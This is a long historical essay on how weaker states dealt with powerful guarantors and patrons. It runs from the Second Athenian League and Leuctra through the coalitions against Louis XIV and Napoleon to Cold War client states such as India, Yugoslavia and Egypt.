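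Thebes and Chios were already allies, and many other cities joined, including Thasos, which Athens had besieged under the first league, and the Chalkidians of Thrace, the federation that Olynthus led. Some may have joined under pressure. *The Aristoteles Decree and the Expansion of the Second Athenian League* (2006) links the names on one side of the stone to campaigns that ancient writers describe, so an Athenian fleet may have been nearby when some of these cities joined.

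### Who beat Sparta?

By 371 BC Athens had fallen out with Thebes, which was attacking smaller cities friendly to Athens, and the Athenians sent envoys to Sparta to make peace. According to Xenophon, the terms required every state to withdraw its governors, disband its forces and leave the cities independent. If anyone broke the peace, any state could help the victim but none had to, so the Greeks had given up on a compulsory guarantee. The Thebans again claimed to represent all Boeotia, and when Agesilaus again refused to accept this, they stayed outside the peace.

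A Spartan called Prothous proposed that Sparta disband its army, as it had sworn to do, and then lead whichever cities volunteered against anyone who violated the others' independence. The assembly dismissed this as nonsense and ordered the army to march on Thebes unless the Thebans freed the Boeotian cities. The two sides met at Leuctra, where the Thebans formed up at least fifty men deep, against about twelve on the Spartan side. Xenophon reports that almost a thousand of the Spartan force died, including about 400 of the 700 full citizens present. Sparta's allies had no will to keep fighting, and some were not sorry that Sparta had lost.

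At Leuctra, Thebes had no allies except the other Boeotians. Athens had abandoned Thebes before the battle, although Hume thought it did so after the Theban victory. Athens's league, whose charter named Sparta as the enemy, therefore did not defeat Sparta. Athenian help had mattered earlier, when Thebes was weaker. The wars between then and Leuctra also gave the Thebans a well-trained cavalry, which quickly routed Sparta's horsemen in the battle.

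The Mantineans rebuilt their wall. Xenophon says that when Agesilaus came to ask them to wait for Spartan approval, the officials refused to assemble the people to hear him. But the Greeks still had no trustworthy guarantor after getting rid of one overbearing power. By 362 BC, according to Xenophon, the Mantineans and several of their neighbours had concluded that Thebes wanted to keep the Peloponnese weak in order to enslave it.

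### Athens and the Social War

Leuctra also removed the threat that the Athenian league existed to counter, but Athens kept the league going. It collected money from members, calling it "contributions" rather than tribute. After capturing Samos in 365 BC, it settled Athenians there, which broke the spirit of the charter more than its wording because Samos was outside the league. By 356 BC it also had a garrison on Andros, which the charter lists as a member. This did break the wording, though Athens could plead that it was at war by then. Historians judge this record differently. *Isocrates, IG ii2 43* describes a resurgence of Athenian imperialism, while an article on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, says that Athens mostly kept its promises and never imposed a system of government on its allies.

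In 357 BC Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium rebelled against Athens. The orator Demosthenes later recalled that they had accused Athens of plotting against them. Mausolus, who governed Caria, in what is now south-western Turkey, for the Persian king, supported them. History of War's *Siege of Samos, 356 BC* recounts that they defeated an Athenian force at Chios, raised a fleet of 100 ships and besieged Samos. The Athenian general Chares, short of money, hired himself out to a Persian governor in revolt against the king, Artaxerxes III. The king then demanded that Athens recall Chares and began preparing a large fleet. According to History of War's *Social War 357-55 BC (Greece)*, the war ended with Athens recognising the independence of the four rebels and of Corcyra, and Mytilene was among several other cities that took advantage of the peace.

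### Written limits or the power to leave?

Sparta swore to respect the cities' independence and then garrisoned Thebes when no other power was ready to punish it, so the oath alone didn't restrain it. Athens is harder to judge. It wrote strict limits on itself into its charter in 377 BC, when it badly needed allies against Sparta, so either the charter or the need could explain its early good behaviour. The years after Leuctra are a better test, because the promises about garrisons and land had not changed but Athens had less to fear from Sparta. Its conduct got worse, which suggests that the allies' power to leave had restrained it more than the charter had.

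The charter may still have helped. Athens treated its second league less harshly than its first. That may be partly because Athens was weaker by then, but the charter also gave the allies a public list of acts that would justify resistance.

A city's power to leave depended heavily on having ships and a willing outside backer. Mytilene had a navy in 428 BC, but its backer came too late. The rebels of 357 BC acted together, had a fleet and found a backer nearby. Even then, cities usually left after an abuse, and the prospect of their leaving seldom prevented one. The best evidence that it sometimes did is the Mytileneans' claim that their navy had restrained Athens, but they made this claim while pleading for help.

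Leaving could also put a city under the control of the allies who had helped it leave. Rhodes won its independence from Athens with help from the Carians. A few years later, Demosthenes told the Athenians that the Rhodians had let the Carians into their own citadel and were now slaves to barbarians.

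## How did coalitions stop Louis XIV and Napoleon?

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and gave the princes of the Holy Roman Empire two foreign guarantors, France and Sweden. The Empire was a loose union of several hundred German principalities and cities under an emperor, nearly always a Habsburg from Austria. Its Protestant princes feared that the Emperor would go back on the religious concessions he had just made. France, still at war with Spain, feared that the Emperor would help his Spanish cousins. The historian Patrick Milton explains that the settlement eased both fears by allowing France to aid the princes if the Emperor broke his word and by barring the Emperor from assisting Spain. No earlier treaty had given a foreign power a legal right to intervene inside another state to protect its people's rights.

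According to the Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017), every party had to "defend and protect all and every article of this peace against anyone," so the Emperor and the princes were guarantors along with France and Sweden. But guarantors had to wait three years before using force for an injured party, so the guarantee was little help in an emergency.

In 1658 the archbishops of Mainz, Trier and Cologne and several other princes, both Catholic and Protestant, formed the League of the Rhine with France and Sweden. They swore to uphold the 1648 treaties and to refuse passage to troops marching against France. They left out the Emperor, whom they considered the biggest threat to their liberties. For a few years it suited them to have a distant protector against a nearer one. They could still work with the Emperor when they needed to, and in 1664 the League sent 6,000 men to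 fight the Ottomans alongside his army.

### Louis XIV turns the guarantee to his own use

Louis XIV took personal control of the French government in 1661. Six years later he invaded the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium and Luxembourg. These lands belonged to the Empire, but the 1648 treaty with France had exempted them from the guarantee. France argued that the exemption was permanent, and Spain argued that it had lapsed when their war ended in 1659. The treaty's wording was ambiguous, and Sparta had benefited from a similar vagueness in the King's Peace.

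The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz took Spain's side. In a 1670 tract, which Milton describes, he warned that Louis wanted to become the arbiter of Germany's quarrels more than he wanted to conquer it. When two princes fell out, France backed whichever was willing to be its ally or client. Leibniz proposed that the princes form a broad alliance to guarantee the Westphalian peace to one another, without necessarily relying on the Emperor. He hoped this would protect them without provoking France, since they would only be promising what the treaties already required.

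Louis went further in 1672, when he attacked the Dutch Republic. He declared that the Republic lay outside the Empire, so any help the Emperor or the princes gave it would violate the Peace of Westphalia. France, a guarantor of the peace, was now using it to forbid them to join a coalition against France. Many princes stopped seeing France as the protector of German liberties and turned to the Emperor, Leopold I.

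In 1741 the German jurist Johann Jacob Schmauss described a guarantee as "nothing other than a right to involve oneself in other affairs" when it served the guarantor's interests. Another German jurist, Johann Jacob Moser, who published a book on the Westphalian guarantee in 1767, wanted to let guarantors use force only if the victim asked for help and the Empire's own courts had failed. He also wanted to ignore the three-year wait, because a victim might suffer unacceptable losses in the meantime. The wait was meant as a safeguard, but it also protected offenders. Moser's two conditions seem better, although a powerful guarantor can usually find a client who will ask it to step in.

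### The coalitions of 1668 and 1672

The first coalition against Louis worked quickly. England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic formed the Triple Alliance in 1668 and, according to Lumen Learning, forced France to return most of what it had taken from Spain. The allies had not fought a campaign against Louis, so this is one of the better examples of a coalition restraining a strong power by the prospect of war alone.

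Louis responded by buying off the alliance's members before he attacked the Dutch. England and Sweden ended up fighting on his side, as did Münster and Cologne, two former members of the League of the Rhine. The Dutch survived because Austria, Spain and Brandenburg came to their aid, but this coalition also broke up when its members made peace separately. In 1679, after Brandenburg's allies had settled, Louis was able to make it return nearly all the land it had conquered from Sweden in northern Germany.

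Louis then set up courts, the Chambers of Reunion, to examine French claims to territory along the border. The courts approved the claims, and French troops occupied the territory. Leibniz accused France of abusing its position as guarantor. Louis had also encouraged the Ottomans, because they could keep Leopold, a likely opponent, busy with little French effort. When an Ottoman army reached Vienna in 1683, Leopold needed his own army in the east. The next year, he and Spain temporarily accepted the French gains in the Truce of Regensburg.

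Some recent historians think Louis mainly wanted fortresses to defend his frontier. But he was taking them by force, so his neighbours had good reason to suspect worse. In 1686 the Emperor, Spain, Sweden, Bavaria, Saxony and other German states formed the League of Augsburg to prevent further French expansion.

The coalition did not deter Louis. Leopold was winning against the Ottomans and would soon be able to move troops west, so Louis had a reason to strike before the coalition grew stronger. He also wanted to install his own candidate as archbishop of Cologne and to encourage the Ottomans to keep fighting. In 1688 he invaded the Rhineland, where his army devastated Mannheim, Heidelberg, Speyer and Worms.

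### The Grand Alliances

The destruction in the Rhineland helped unite Louis's enemies. In May 1689 Leopold and the Dutch Republic signed the Grand Alliance. The Dutch leader, William III, had just taken the English throne from James II, and he added England's signature later that year. Leopold, a Catholic, consulted his theologians before allying with a Protestant who had overthrown a Catholic king. Spain and Savoy joined in 1690. The allies faced a French army that reached roughly 340,000 men in the 1690s.

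Almost every member wanted something in return for joining. Leopold wanted support for his family's claim to Spain, whose king had no children. Savoy wanted its lost territory back. Ernest Augustus of Hanover wanted to become an elector, one of the few princes who chose the emperor. He hired out regiments to the allies but also listened to French offers of support if he stayed neutral. In 1691, when Leopold still hadn't given him what he wanted, he withdrew some of his troops. He got his title the next year and then formally joined the alliance. Louis had tried to exploit the allies' competing ambitions, but the allies could also use Ernest Augustus's ambition to win him over.

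Savoy defected in 1696, when Louis gave it the fortress of Pinerolo. That exposed the Spanish and Austrian troops in Italy and let Louis move his own men elsewhere. William then made peace in return for French recognition of his crown, and the Emperor couldn't carry on without British and Dutch money. The coalition had stopped Louis but did not reverse all his gains. Under the Peace of Ryswick in 1697, France returned Luxembourg, Lorraine and several positions on the Rhine but kept Strasbourg.

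Three years later Charles II of Spain died childless. Spain also ruled the southern Netherlands, much of Italy and a huge empire in the Americas. France, Britain and the Dutch had signed two treaties to divide these lands, because none of them wanted a rival to inherit them all. Charles wanted to keep them together, so he left everything to Louis's grandson Philip, or to Leopold's younger son Charles if the French refused. Louis accepted, and in 1701 Britain, the Dutch and the Emperor revived the Grand Alliance.

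The war was expensive, especially for Austria. When Leopold's banker Samuel Oppenheimer died in 1703, the treasury could repay only about half of the 11 million florins he had advanced since 1701. British and Dutch money kept Austria fighting, and its lenders used the opportunity to question Leopold's treatment of Hungarian Protestants. The alliance also bullied smaller states it claimed to be protecting. When Wolfenbüttel and Gotha wavered, Hanover and Prussia sent large forces to their borders, and the two states received requests to hire out their regiments.

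Savoy changed sides again in 1703, this time for a promise of land from Milan. Portugal joined the allies too, but only after they promised to drive Philip out of Spain. They had originally meant to divide the inheritance and let him keep Spain. By 1709 Louis was ready to make peace, but the allies also demanded that he help remove Philip, his grandson, from the Spanish throne. Louis refused, and the war went on.

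Then in 1711 Leopold's elder son, the Emperor Joseph I, died. The allies' candidate for Spain, Charles, was now heir to Austria as well. He had done nothing threatening, but Britain and the Dutch saw that uniting Austria and Spain might be as dangerous as uniting France and Spain. Their reaction fits Hume's view that the Greeks turned on any leading state better than it fits Walt's view that intentions matter a great deal.

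Britain's new Tory government had already opened talks with France. According to EBSCO, it halted British military operations in May 1712. The remaining allies lost the battle of Denain two months later, and the Dutch and others eventually accepted terms that Britain and France had largely arranged. The treaty of 1701 had forbidden such separate deals.

### What did the Utrecht treaties require?

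Under the settlement of 1713 and 1714, Philip kept Spain and its colonies, while Austria received most of Spain's possessions in Italy and the Netherlands. Philip gave up his claim to the French throne, and the French princes gave up theirs to the Spanish one. Heraldica's *The Treaties of Utrecht (1713)* reproduces the article in which Britain and France promised to enforce these renunciations "with joint Counsel and Forces," on the grounds that Europe's security and liberties could not bear the union of the two kingdoms.

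*The peace of Utrecht and the balance of power* (Oxford University Press, 2014) identifies the British–Spanish treaty of July 1713 as the one that put the balance of power into the body of an article. The treaty barred the French and Spanish crowns from ever uniting, on the grounds that peace in Europe depended on that balance. This ban overrode the normal order of inheritance, on which most European rulers based their right to rule.

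Unlike the Athenian league's charter, in which Athens promised to use its power well, the Utrecht article limited how much power one man could inherit. A breach would have been easy to spot, since nobody could secretly become king of both France and Spain. But the article had no general rule against becoming too strong by other means, such as conquest, trade or a larger army.

Britain and France, enemies for most of the previous quarter-century, jointly upheld the settlement until 1740. Historians disagree about how much the idea of balance affected later conduct. An Oxford University Press publication finds few direct references to it in eighteenth-century treaties, nearly all of them about royal successions. Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, finds such references in virtually every important treaty but thinks the great powers were insincere. He argues that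 states repeatedly tried to dismember or destroy their rivals, and that wars stayed relatively limited more because of debt and small armies than because of a shared belief in equilibrium.

### Seven coalitions against France

In the 1790s France's revolutionary government introduced mass conscription, which let it raise much larger armies. Napoleon Bonaparte, who took power in 1799, used these armies to dominate most of the continent. The Westphalian guarantee was useless against him. In March 1804 French troops crossed into the Holy Roman Empire and seized the duke of Enghien, a prince of the exiled French royal family, and a French court had him shot. Russia, a guarantor since 1779, and Sweden demanded that the Emperor respond, but he refused.

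Historians usually count seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815:

| Coalition | Main members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, the Dutch Republic | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, the Ottoman Empire | Russia withdrew, Austria made peace in 1801 and Britain in 1802 |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Sweden | Austria made peace after Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz |
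| Fourth, 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia, Sweden | France beat Prussia at Jena and Russia at Friedland |
| Fifth, 1809 | Britain, Austria | Austria made peace after losing at Wagram |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Britain, Austria, Sweden | The allies took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | Napoleon lost at Waterloo and abdicated again |

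The early coalitions had ample resources but did not use them together. In the First Coalition, Prussia made a separate peace after losses in the Rhineland, while it was also dividing Poland with Austria and Russia. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, blames much of the Second Coalition's failure on another quarrel over Poland among the same three powers. Russia's withdrawal also owed much to the erratic temper of its tsar, Paul I.

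The coalition of 1805 lost mainly because its members were far apart and the French moved fast. Napoleon marched his army from the Channel coast into southern Germany and trapped an Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians could reach it. He entered Vienna in November and beat the combined Austrian and Russian forces at Austerlitz in December, too far inland for Britain's navy to help.

Prussia had stayed out of the Third Coalition, and after Austerlitz it accepted Hanover, a German possession of the British king, from Napoleon. It then discovered that he had offered to return Hanover to Britain. In October 1806 Prussia went to war while its Russian allies were still far away, and it lost most of its army within weeks. If it had fought a year earlier, Napoleon would have faced Austria, Russia and Prussia at once.

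### The Confederation of the Rhine

Napoleon also organised a coalition of his own. On 12 July 1806 sixteen states in southern and western Germany signed a treaty to form the Confederation of the Rhine. German History in Documents and Images' *The Founding of the Confederation of the Rhine* recounts that Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg had helped France defeat Austria the year before. On 1 August a French envoy told the Diet, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, that the princes had left the Empire. According to his declaration, reproduced in the Center for History and New Media's *The Confederation of the Rhine*, they aimed to secure themselves "against future emergencies." Five days later the last Holy Roman Emperor, Francis II, gave up his crown.

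The treaty named Napoleon as Protector but left his duties vague. It let him choose the next prince-primate, who was supposed to chair a federal assembly that never met, but it did not oblige him to defend the members' territory. France alone could decide when the Confederation should mobilise, and Napoleon usually made peace without consulting the members.

They still gained a good deal. The rulers of Bavaria and Württemberg became kings, and those of Baden, Hesse-Darmstadt and Berg became grand dukes. Members absorbed many of the tiny states around them and had more power over their own subjects, which some used for reform. Bavaria, for example, introduced equality before the law in 1808 and ended serfdom.

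In return they had to supply soldiers. The original members owed Napoleon 63,000 men, according to Military Wiki's *Confederation of the Rhine*. The 1823 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica adds 2,000 from Würzburg, 20,000 from Saxony and 25,000 from Westphalia, a kingdom Napoleon had created for his brother Jérôme. Confederation troops fought in Spain and Russia and against Austria. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, estimates that they made up perhaps a third of the army that invaded Russia in 1812, or 200,000 men, though other estimates are much lower.

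The princes who joined Napoleon's Confederation of the Rhine could easily have been both Schweller's jackals, who joined for profit, and Whiteneck's reluctant clients, who joined because they had to. Whiteneck stresses coercion, and Napoleon had an army in southern Germany when he formed the Confederation. Talks had dragged on for six months before he summoned the princes' envoys to hurry them up, according to *Confederation of the Rhine* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article. But the rulers also got titles and their neighbours' land, and some had fought for France before the Confederation existed.

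The Confederation also frightened Prussia. Napoleon had gathered these client states for protection against his rivals, but doing so gave Prussia another reason to fight him. Lumen Learning's *The Confederation of the Rhine* describes the Confederation as the last provocation before the war of 1806.

Bavaria stayed with Napoleon until October 1813. It had sent some 30,000 men to Russia, and few came back. On 8 October, eight days before the battle of Leipzig began, it signed the Treaty of Ried with Austria. Bavaria left the Confederation and promised the allies at least 36,000 men, and Austria guaranteed its independence and compensation for any land it had to give up. Bavaria had borne the heavy burdens of French protection for years, and it switched sides once Napoleon looked beatable and the allies offered good terms.

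Heraldica notes that nearly all the Confederation's members survived the peace settlement of 1815. But Saxony, whose king stuck with Napoleon through Leipzig, lost much of its territory to Prussia. A client that switched sides at the right moment could keep most of what Napoleon had given it, so his gifts must have been a poor guarantee of loyalty.

### What had changed by 1813?

Napoleon lost most of an army of about 600,000 when he invaded Russia. Prussia, which had sent troops with him, changed sides in early 1813. In terms of the resistance threshold, resistance suddenly had a better chance of success, and British money reduced the cost of fighting. Whiteneck puts Britain's total subsidies at £9.5 million for 1793 to 1802 and £23.25 million for 1803 to 1812. In June 1813 Britain promised about £1.3 million more to Russia and £0.7 million to Prussia for the rest of that year.

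Money and Napoleon's losses in Russia were not quite enough to defeat him. He raised a new army and beat the Russians and Prussians twice in May. Austria could then join him, join them or stay out. It offered to mediate, and when Napoleon would not accept its terms, it declared war in August. He now faced Russia, Prussia and Austria together for the first time.

The allies had also learned to counter Napoleon's speed. They agreed to retreat from any army he led in person and to attack those his marshals commanded. This wore down his forces until the allies could combine theirs. At Leipzig, from 16 to 19 October, more than 300,000 allied soldiers defeated about 200,000 under Napoleon, and the Confederation of the Rhine collapsed.

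When the allies invaded France, any of them might still have made a separate peace. In March 1814 Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia signed the Treaty of Chaumont, whose text is in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. Each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field, not to negotiate separately with France, and to keep fighting until they had achieved their agreed aims. Britain also agreed to pay the other three £5 million for the year, split equally, which was over half of what it had paid all its allies between 1793 and 1802.

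The promise at Chaumont was not new, as Britain's conduct in 1712 shows. This time the signatories already had armies in France, and Napoleon abdicated about a month later, so they didn't have to keep the promise for long. By January 1815 Britain and Austria had signed a secret treaty with France against Russia and Prussia, because the four allies disagreed about Poland and Saxony. Napoleon's return from exile in March brought them back together.

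### Did European states really balance?

The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that states balanced against threats much less often than balance-of-power theorists suppose. They often hid, by staying neutral or ignoring the danger. They also joined the stronger side, or tried to remove the danger through agreed rules and institutions, which Schroeder called transcending. Many balanced only after another policy had failed.

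According to Whiteneck, the political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo used Schroeder's history to ask why Napoleon's potential opponents failed to combine effectively until his defeat in Russia. Between 1798 and 1812 he was plainly dangerous, and they had more resources than he did. Rosecrance and Lo think he kept them apart with a mixture of rewards and believable threats.

Whiteneck replies that most of these states did fight, and gave up only after losing. Between 1792 and 1815, Britain was at war with France for 22 years, Russia for 13½, Austria for 13 and Prussia for 8. Austria made peace after Hohenlinden and Austerlitz, and Russia after Friedland. When a state makes peace because an enemy army is near its capital, there is little reason to think it chose the winning side out of greed.

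That is persuasive for Austria, which came back after each defeat. It is less persuasive for Prussia, which stayed neutral from 1795 to 1806 and then took Hanover, or for Bavaria, which grew rich as Napoleon's ally. Whiteneck counts a state's return to the coalition as evidence of what it had wanted all along, but a state might also return because the odds had changed.

His most useful contribution is a simple game. A continental state can join a coalition or stay out, and France can offer it a reward or threaten it. In each cell below, the first number is the state's ranking of the outcome and the second is France's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

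| | France offers a reward | France threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Without active British help** | | |
| State stays out | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| State joins | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **With active British help** | | |
| State stays out | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State joins | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |

Without British help, a threatened state stays out of the coalition because it prefers an outcome worth 2 to one worth 1, and France gets its best result. With British money and troops, the state responds to the same threat by joining, because it now prefers an outcome worth 4 to one worth 1. Whiteneck uses this to explain why continental powers fought when Britain was committed and hid when it wasn't.

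Once Britain is helping, France ends up with 2 if it threatens a state but 3 if it rewards it, because the reward keeps that state out of the coalition. If France could foresee this, it would treat its neighbours better because they could join the coalition. Napoleon mostly went on threatening them anyway, so he either misjudged the coalition or thought he could beat it, as he usually could until 1812.

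Schroeder's argument works best for states that had something to gain or little chance of winning, such as Hanover in 1691 and Bavaria in 1806. His idea of transcending also fits the Westphalian guarantee and the attempts to divide Spain's empire before its king died. The case for balancing is strongest for Britain, Austria and the Dutch Republic, which were large or rich enough to affect the outcome and kept returning to fight France. Their persistence eventually defeated Louis and Napoleon, but it took more than four decades against Louis and more than two against Napoleon. It did little to protect the people of Heidelberg and Mannheim in the meantime.

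## How did weaker states use rival protectors during the Cold War?

Bavaria left Napoleon in 1813, once he looked beatable and his enemies offered to guarantee its independence. During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to about 1990, many weaker states didn't have to wait for such a moment. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for friends on almost every continent, so a government that fell out with one could often get weapons, food and loans from the other. Political scientists call the protector the patron and the weaker state the client. Few patrons promised as much as a guarantor does, but their clients, like a guarantor's subjects, had to judge whether leaving, or threatening to leave, would get them better treatment.

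### What gives a client leverage?

A patron's treatment of a client depends on what the client could get elsewhere, how much the patron would lose if the client left, and whether the patron can stop it from leaving. Suppose a patron's protection is worth 15 to a client before the patron takes anything in return. A rival's offer is worth 10, but switching would take 3 off that, because the client would have to retrain its army and find new markets. Leaving is worth 7, so the patron can take up to 8 before the client would gain by going.

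| Client's situation | Value of leaving | Most the patron can take |
|---|---|---|
| A rival offers 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 8 |
| A rival offers 10, but the client expects a punishment of 6 | 10 − 3 − 6 = 1 | 14 |
| No rival, and independence is worth 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 14 |

In this example, a patron that can punish a client for leaving is in as strong a position as one with no rival. The client's threat to leave also restrains the patron only if the patron wants to keep it as a client. A patron that values the client at only 2 has little reason to give up an abuse it values at 5.

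Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Client States* (2010) describes a school of thought, associated with the theorist Hans Morgenthau, which held that client states could extort money, weapons and political favours by threatening to defect. But the two sides may misjudge how much they need each other. Pakistan let the United States gather intelligence on the Soviet Union from its territory, and *Not at Any Price* (Bolsinger, 2021) finds that how much each side depended on the other was decisive even in the secret negotiations over this arrangement.

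Small allies could also influence a patron without threatening to leave. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), Robert Keohane described how they bargained openly with Washington, cultivated particular American agencies, and appealed to American interest groups and voters. A military service that wanted to keep a base abroad might argue the host country's case. James's *Influencing the United States* updates this list fifty years later and adds the political and institutional bonds that allies build with Washington. These methods might also help the clients of a patron with no rival, but many of the bases mattered to Washington because they helped it watch and deter the Soviet Union.

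### Non-alignment from Bandung to Belgrade

In April 1955 representatives of 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia. Egypt, India and China were prominent there, according to *What to Do about Nasser's Egypt* (2018). The conference included both a NATO member, Turkey, and a Soviet ally, China. Non-alignment, the policy of joining neither superpower's bloc, developed separately around Jawaharlal Nehru of India, Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt and Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia.

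Nehru, Nasser and Tito wanted somewhat different things. Nehru wanted India to judge each international quarrel for itself and accept development help from anyone. Nasser wanted weapons without signing a defence pact. Tito had already lost his place in one bloc and didn't want to join the other. They met on the Adriatic island of Brioni in July 1956, but according to *Non-Alignment, 1946–1965*, Nehru considered this just a "friendly call" and opposed a larger conference for the next four years. Lüthi (2020), in *Non-Alignment*, credits Nehru with helping to create the policy of non-alignment, and Tito and Nasser with establishing the movement. Its first summit met in Belgrade in September 1961, with delegates from 25 countries, according to Frontline's *1961*.

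Tito and Nehru insisted in 1954 that non-alignment differed from neutrality, which they considered passive. A non-aligned state could condemn either superpower, mediate between them and buy weapons from both. Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's prime minister, said in 1963, "We want to befriend all, and we want aid from everyone."

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement didn't promise to defend one another, so the movement was not a counter-coalition. When China attacked India in October 1962, India asked the United States and Britain for weapons. Other non-aligned governments offered to mediate but sent no troops.

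Members mostly got aid, along with some freedom to annoy the states that supplied it. At Belgrade, Tito verbally attacked the United States and failed to condemn a new Soviet nuclear test. President Kennedy then banned aid to Yugoslavia, but the ban lasted only a few weeks, according to Igrutinović's *The Scope and the Relevance of the US Economic and Military Aid*, a study based on Yugoslav and American archives. Aid resumed on a smaller scale. In 1962 Congress voted to withdraw the normal low tariffs on Yugoslav goods, but it reversed that decision in December 1963, after Tito had visited the White House.

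### India's aid from both sides

India got a great deal of aid from the rivalry between the superpowers. The United States had little interest in Indian development until the Soviet Union began to invest there in the 1950s. In 1961 Washington offered India $1 billion over two years if other donors matched it, and they did. Time magazine calculated that this would bring American aid since 1951 to nearly $5 billion, compared with about $800 million from the Soviet Union. By the end of 1973 the Soviet total had reached $1.94 billion and Eastern Europe had added $487 million, according to the CIA's *Communist Economic Aid Extended to LDCs, 1954-73* (1974). About 5% of communist countries' aid to all recipients was in grants, so most of it had to be repaid.

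Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev estimated that Soviet aid had prompted 70% of Western aid to India. The figure comes from David Engerman's archival history *The Price of Aid*, which Raghavan, Bhagavan and colleagues (2018) discuss in *Roundtable Review*. Khrushchev had reason to exaggerate, but *India's Economic Relations With the USSR and Eastern Europe, 1953 to 1969* (1972) also finds that Soviet aid led the West, especially the United States, to give more.

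Having two suppliers was less useful in a crisis. Before the 1962 war, Nehru thought American aircraft might help India fight China, but Soviet MiG-21s might keep China from attacking, so he chose the MiGs. At that moment China mattered more to the Soviet Union than India did, and Khrushchev delayed the delivery and told China but not India. Manu Bhagavan, one of the reviewers, thinks this in effect gave China permission to attack.

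American support also declined. In 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that aid to India that year was $408 million, half the level of 1967 and 1968. India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in August 1971. When India went to war with Pakistan that December, Washington suspended much of its aid to India. Nixon had a strong reason to favour Pakistan, which had just helped to arrange Kissinger's first, secret visit to China.

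### Yugoslavia leaves Stalin

Tito didn't plan to leave the Soviet camp, but Stalin objected to his talks about a union with Bulgaria and his continued help for the communists in the Greek civil war. On 28 June 1948 the Cominform, an organisation of European communist parties, expelled the Yugoslav party, and the Soviet Union imposed what amounted to economic sanctions.

Igrutinović shows how quickly the United States stepped in. In July 1948 it agreed to release $60 million of Yugoslav gold, and Yugoslavia agreed to pay $17 million for nationalised American property. Early in 1949 President Truman relaxed export controls, and Tito stopped supporting the Greek communists. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, American officials feared that Yugoslavia might be next. In 1951 they agreed to send a first batch of military equipment worth about $30 million, though Tito's government had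 asked for $80 million. The United States, Britain and France also provided just over $600 million in aid, mostly food, by the end of 1955. In 1957 Time's *Yugoslavia* put all American aid since 1948 at more than $1.5 billion.

Tito gave up surprisingly little for American support. Laković and Tasić, in *In NATO's Backyard*, note that the Americans did not insist that Yugoslavia stop being communist. Lees, in *Keeping Tito Afloat*, writes that Truman hoped other Soviet satellites would follow Tito's example, so Yugoslavia's prosperity mattered more to Washington than its small army. Tito stayed out of NATO and refused to adapt his war plans to protect northern Italy. In 1954 President Eisenhower asked him to settle a border dispute with Italy over Trieste, and said that his envoy would look sympathetically at Yugoslavia's economic troubles. Tito settled in October. In November, having already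 made the concession Washington wanted most, the Yugoslavs found the Americans less generous with food aid than they had hoped.

The Soviet Union also had to offer better terms. In May 1955 Khrushchev came to Belgrade, half apologised and signed a declaration that pleased his hosts. Now that a Soviet attack seemed less likely, Tito tired of American inspectors and took Yugoslavia out of the American military programme in December 1957. From the early 1960s he bought most of his modern weapons from the Soviet Union while American food aid continued, so switching protectors had brought Yugoslavia supplies from both powers without putting it under the control of either.

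### Egypt changes patrons twice

In February 1955 an Israeli raid on Gaza convinced Nasser that Egypt needed modern weapons. Western governments set conditions for supplying them. Nasser complained that the United States wanted a defence pact and that France wanted him to stop criticising its rule in North Africa, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Egyptian Czech Arms Deal* recounts. Until September he tried to get American arms on terms that would let him refuse a Soviet offer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*. He told the Americans about the Soviet offer, hoping they would compete with it, but they didn't. On 27 September he announced that he would buy Soviet weapons through Czechoslovakia. The deal was worth at least $83 million, and other estimates are much higher.

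Washington took Nasser's threat more seriously after he carried it out. An American official immediately flew to Cairo, and the American ambassador there urged Washington to give Egypt free weapons, according to JTA's *High U.S. Official Flies to Egypt to Halt Arms Deal with Soviets*.

Both sides then competed to pay for a dam across the Nile at Aswan. Egypt's ambassador in Washington said the Soviet Union had offered to finance the whole $600 million project in return for cotton and rice over thirty years (JTA, *Czech Arms Deal One Shot Arrangement, Dulles Told*). In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered nearly $70 million. But John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, deeply distrusted Nasser. On 19 July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer, and Britain followed. A week later Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal (Sorby 2016). The Soviet Union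 lent about $100 million for the dam in 1958 and $225 million more in 1960.

Nasser did not want to depend on a single patron. In 1958, just after he accepted a $175 million Soviet loan, Time's *Egypt* reported that he seemed uneasy about relying on Moscow. He kept accepting American food, and the United States later helped pay to move ancient temples that the Aswan High Dam's reservoir would have flooded.

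This became harder after Israel defeated Egypt in 1967. Egypt needed a new army, and only the Soviet Union would supply it. Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, thought the Soviets were holding back the weapons he needed to recover the Sinai peninsula from Israel. In July 1972 he ordered about 15,000 Soviet military personnel to leave. Sadat hadn't asked Washington for anything in advance, and it gave him nothing in return. But Moscow soon increased its arms deliveries, and Egypt used the weapons against Israel in October 1973.

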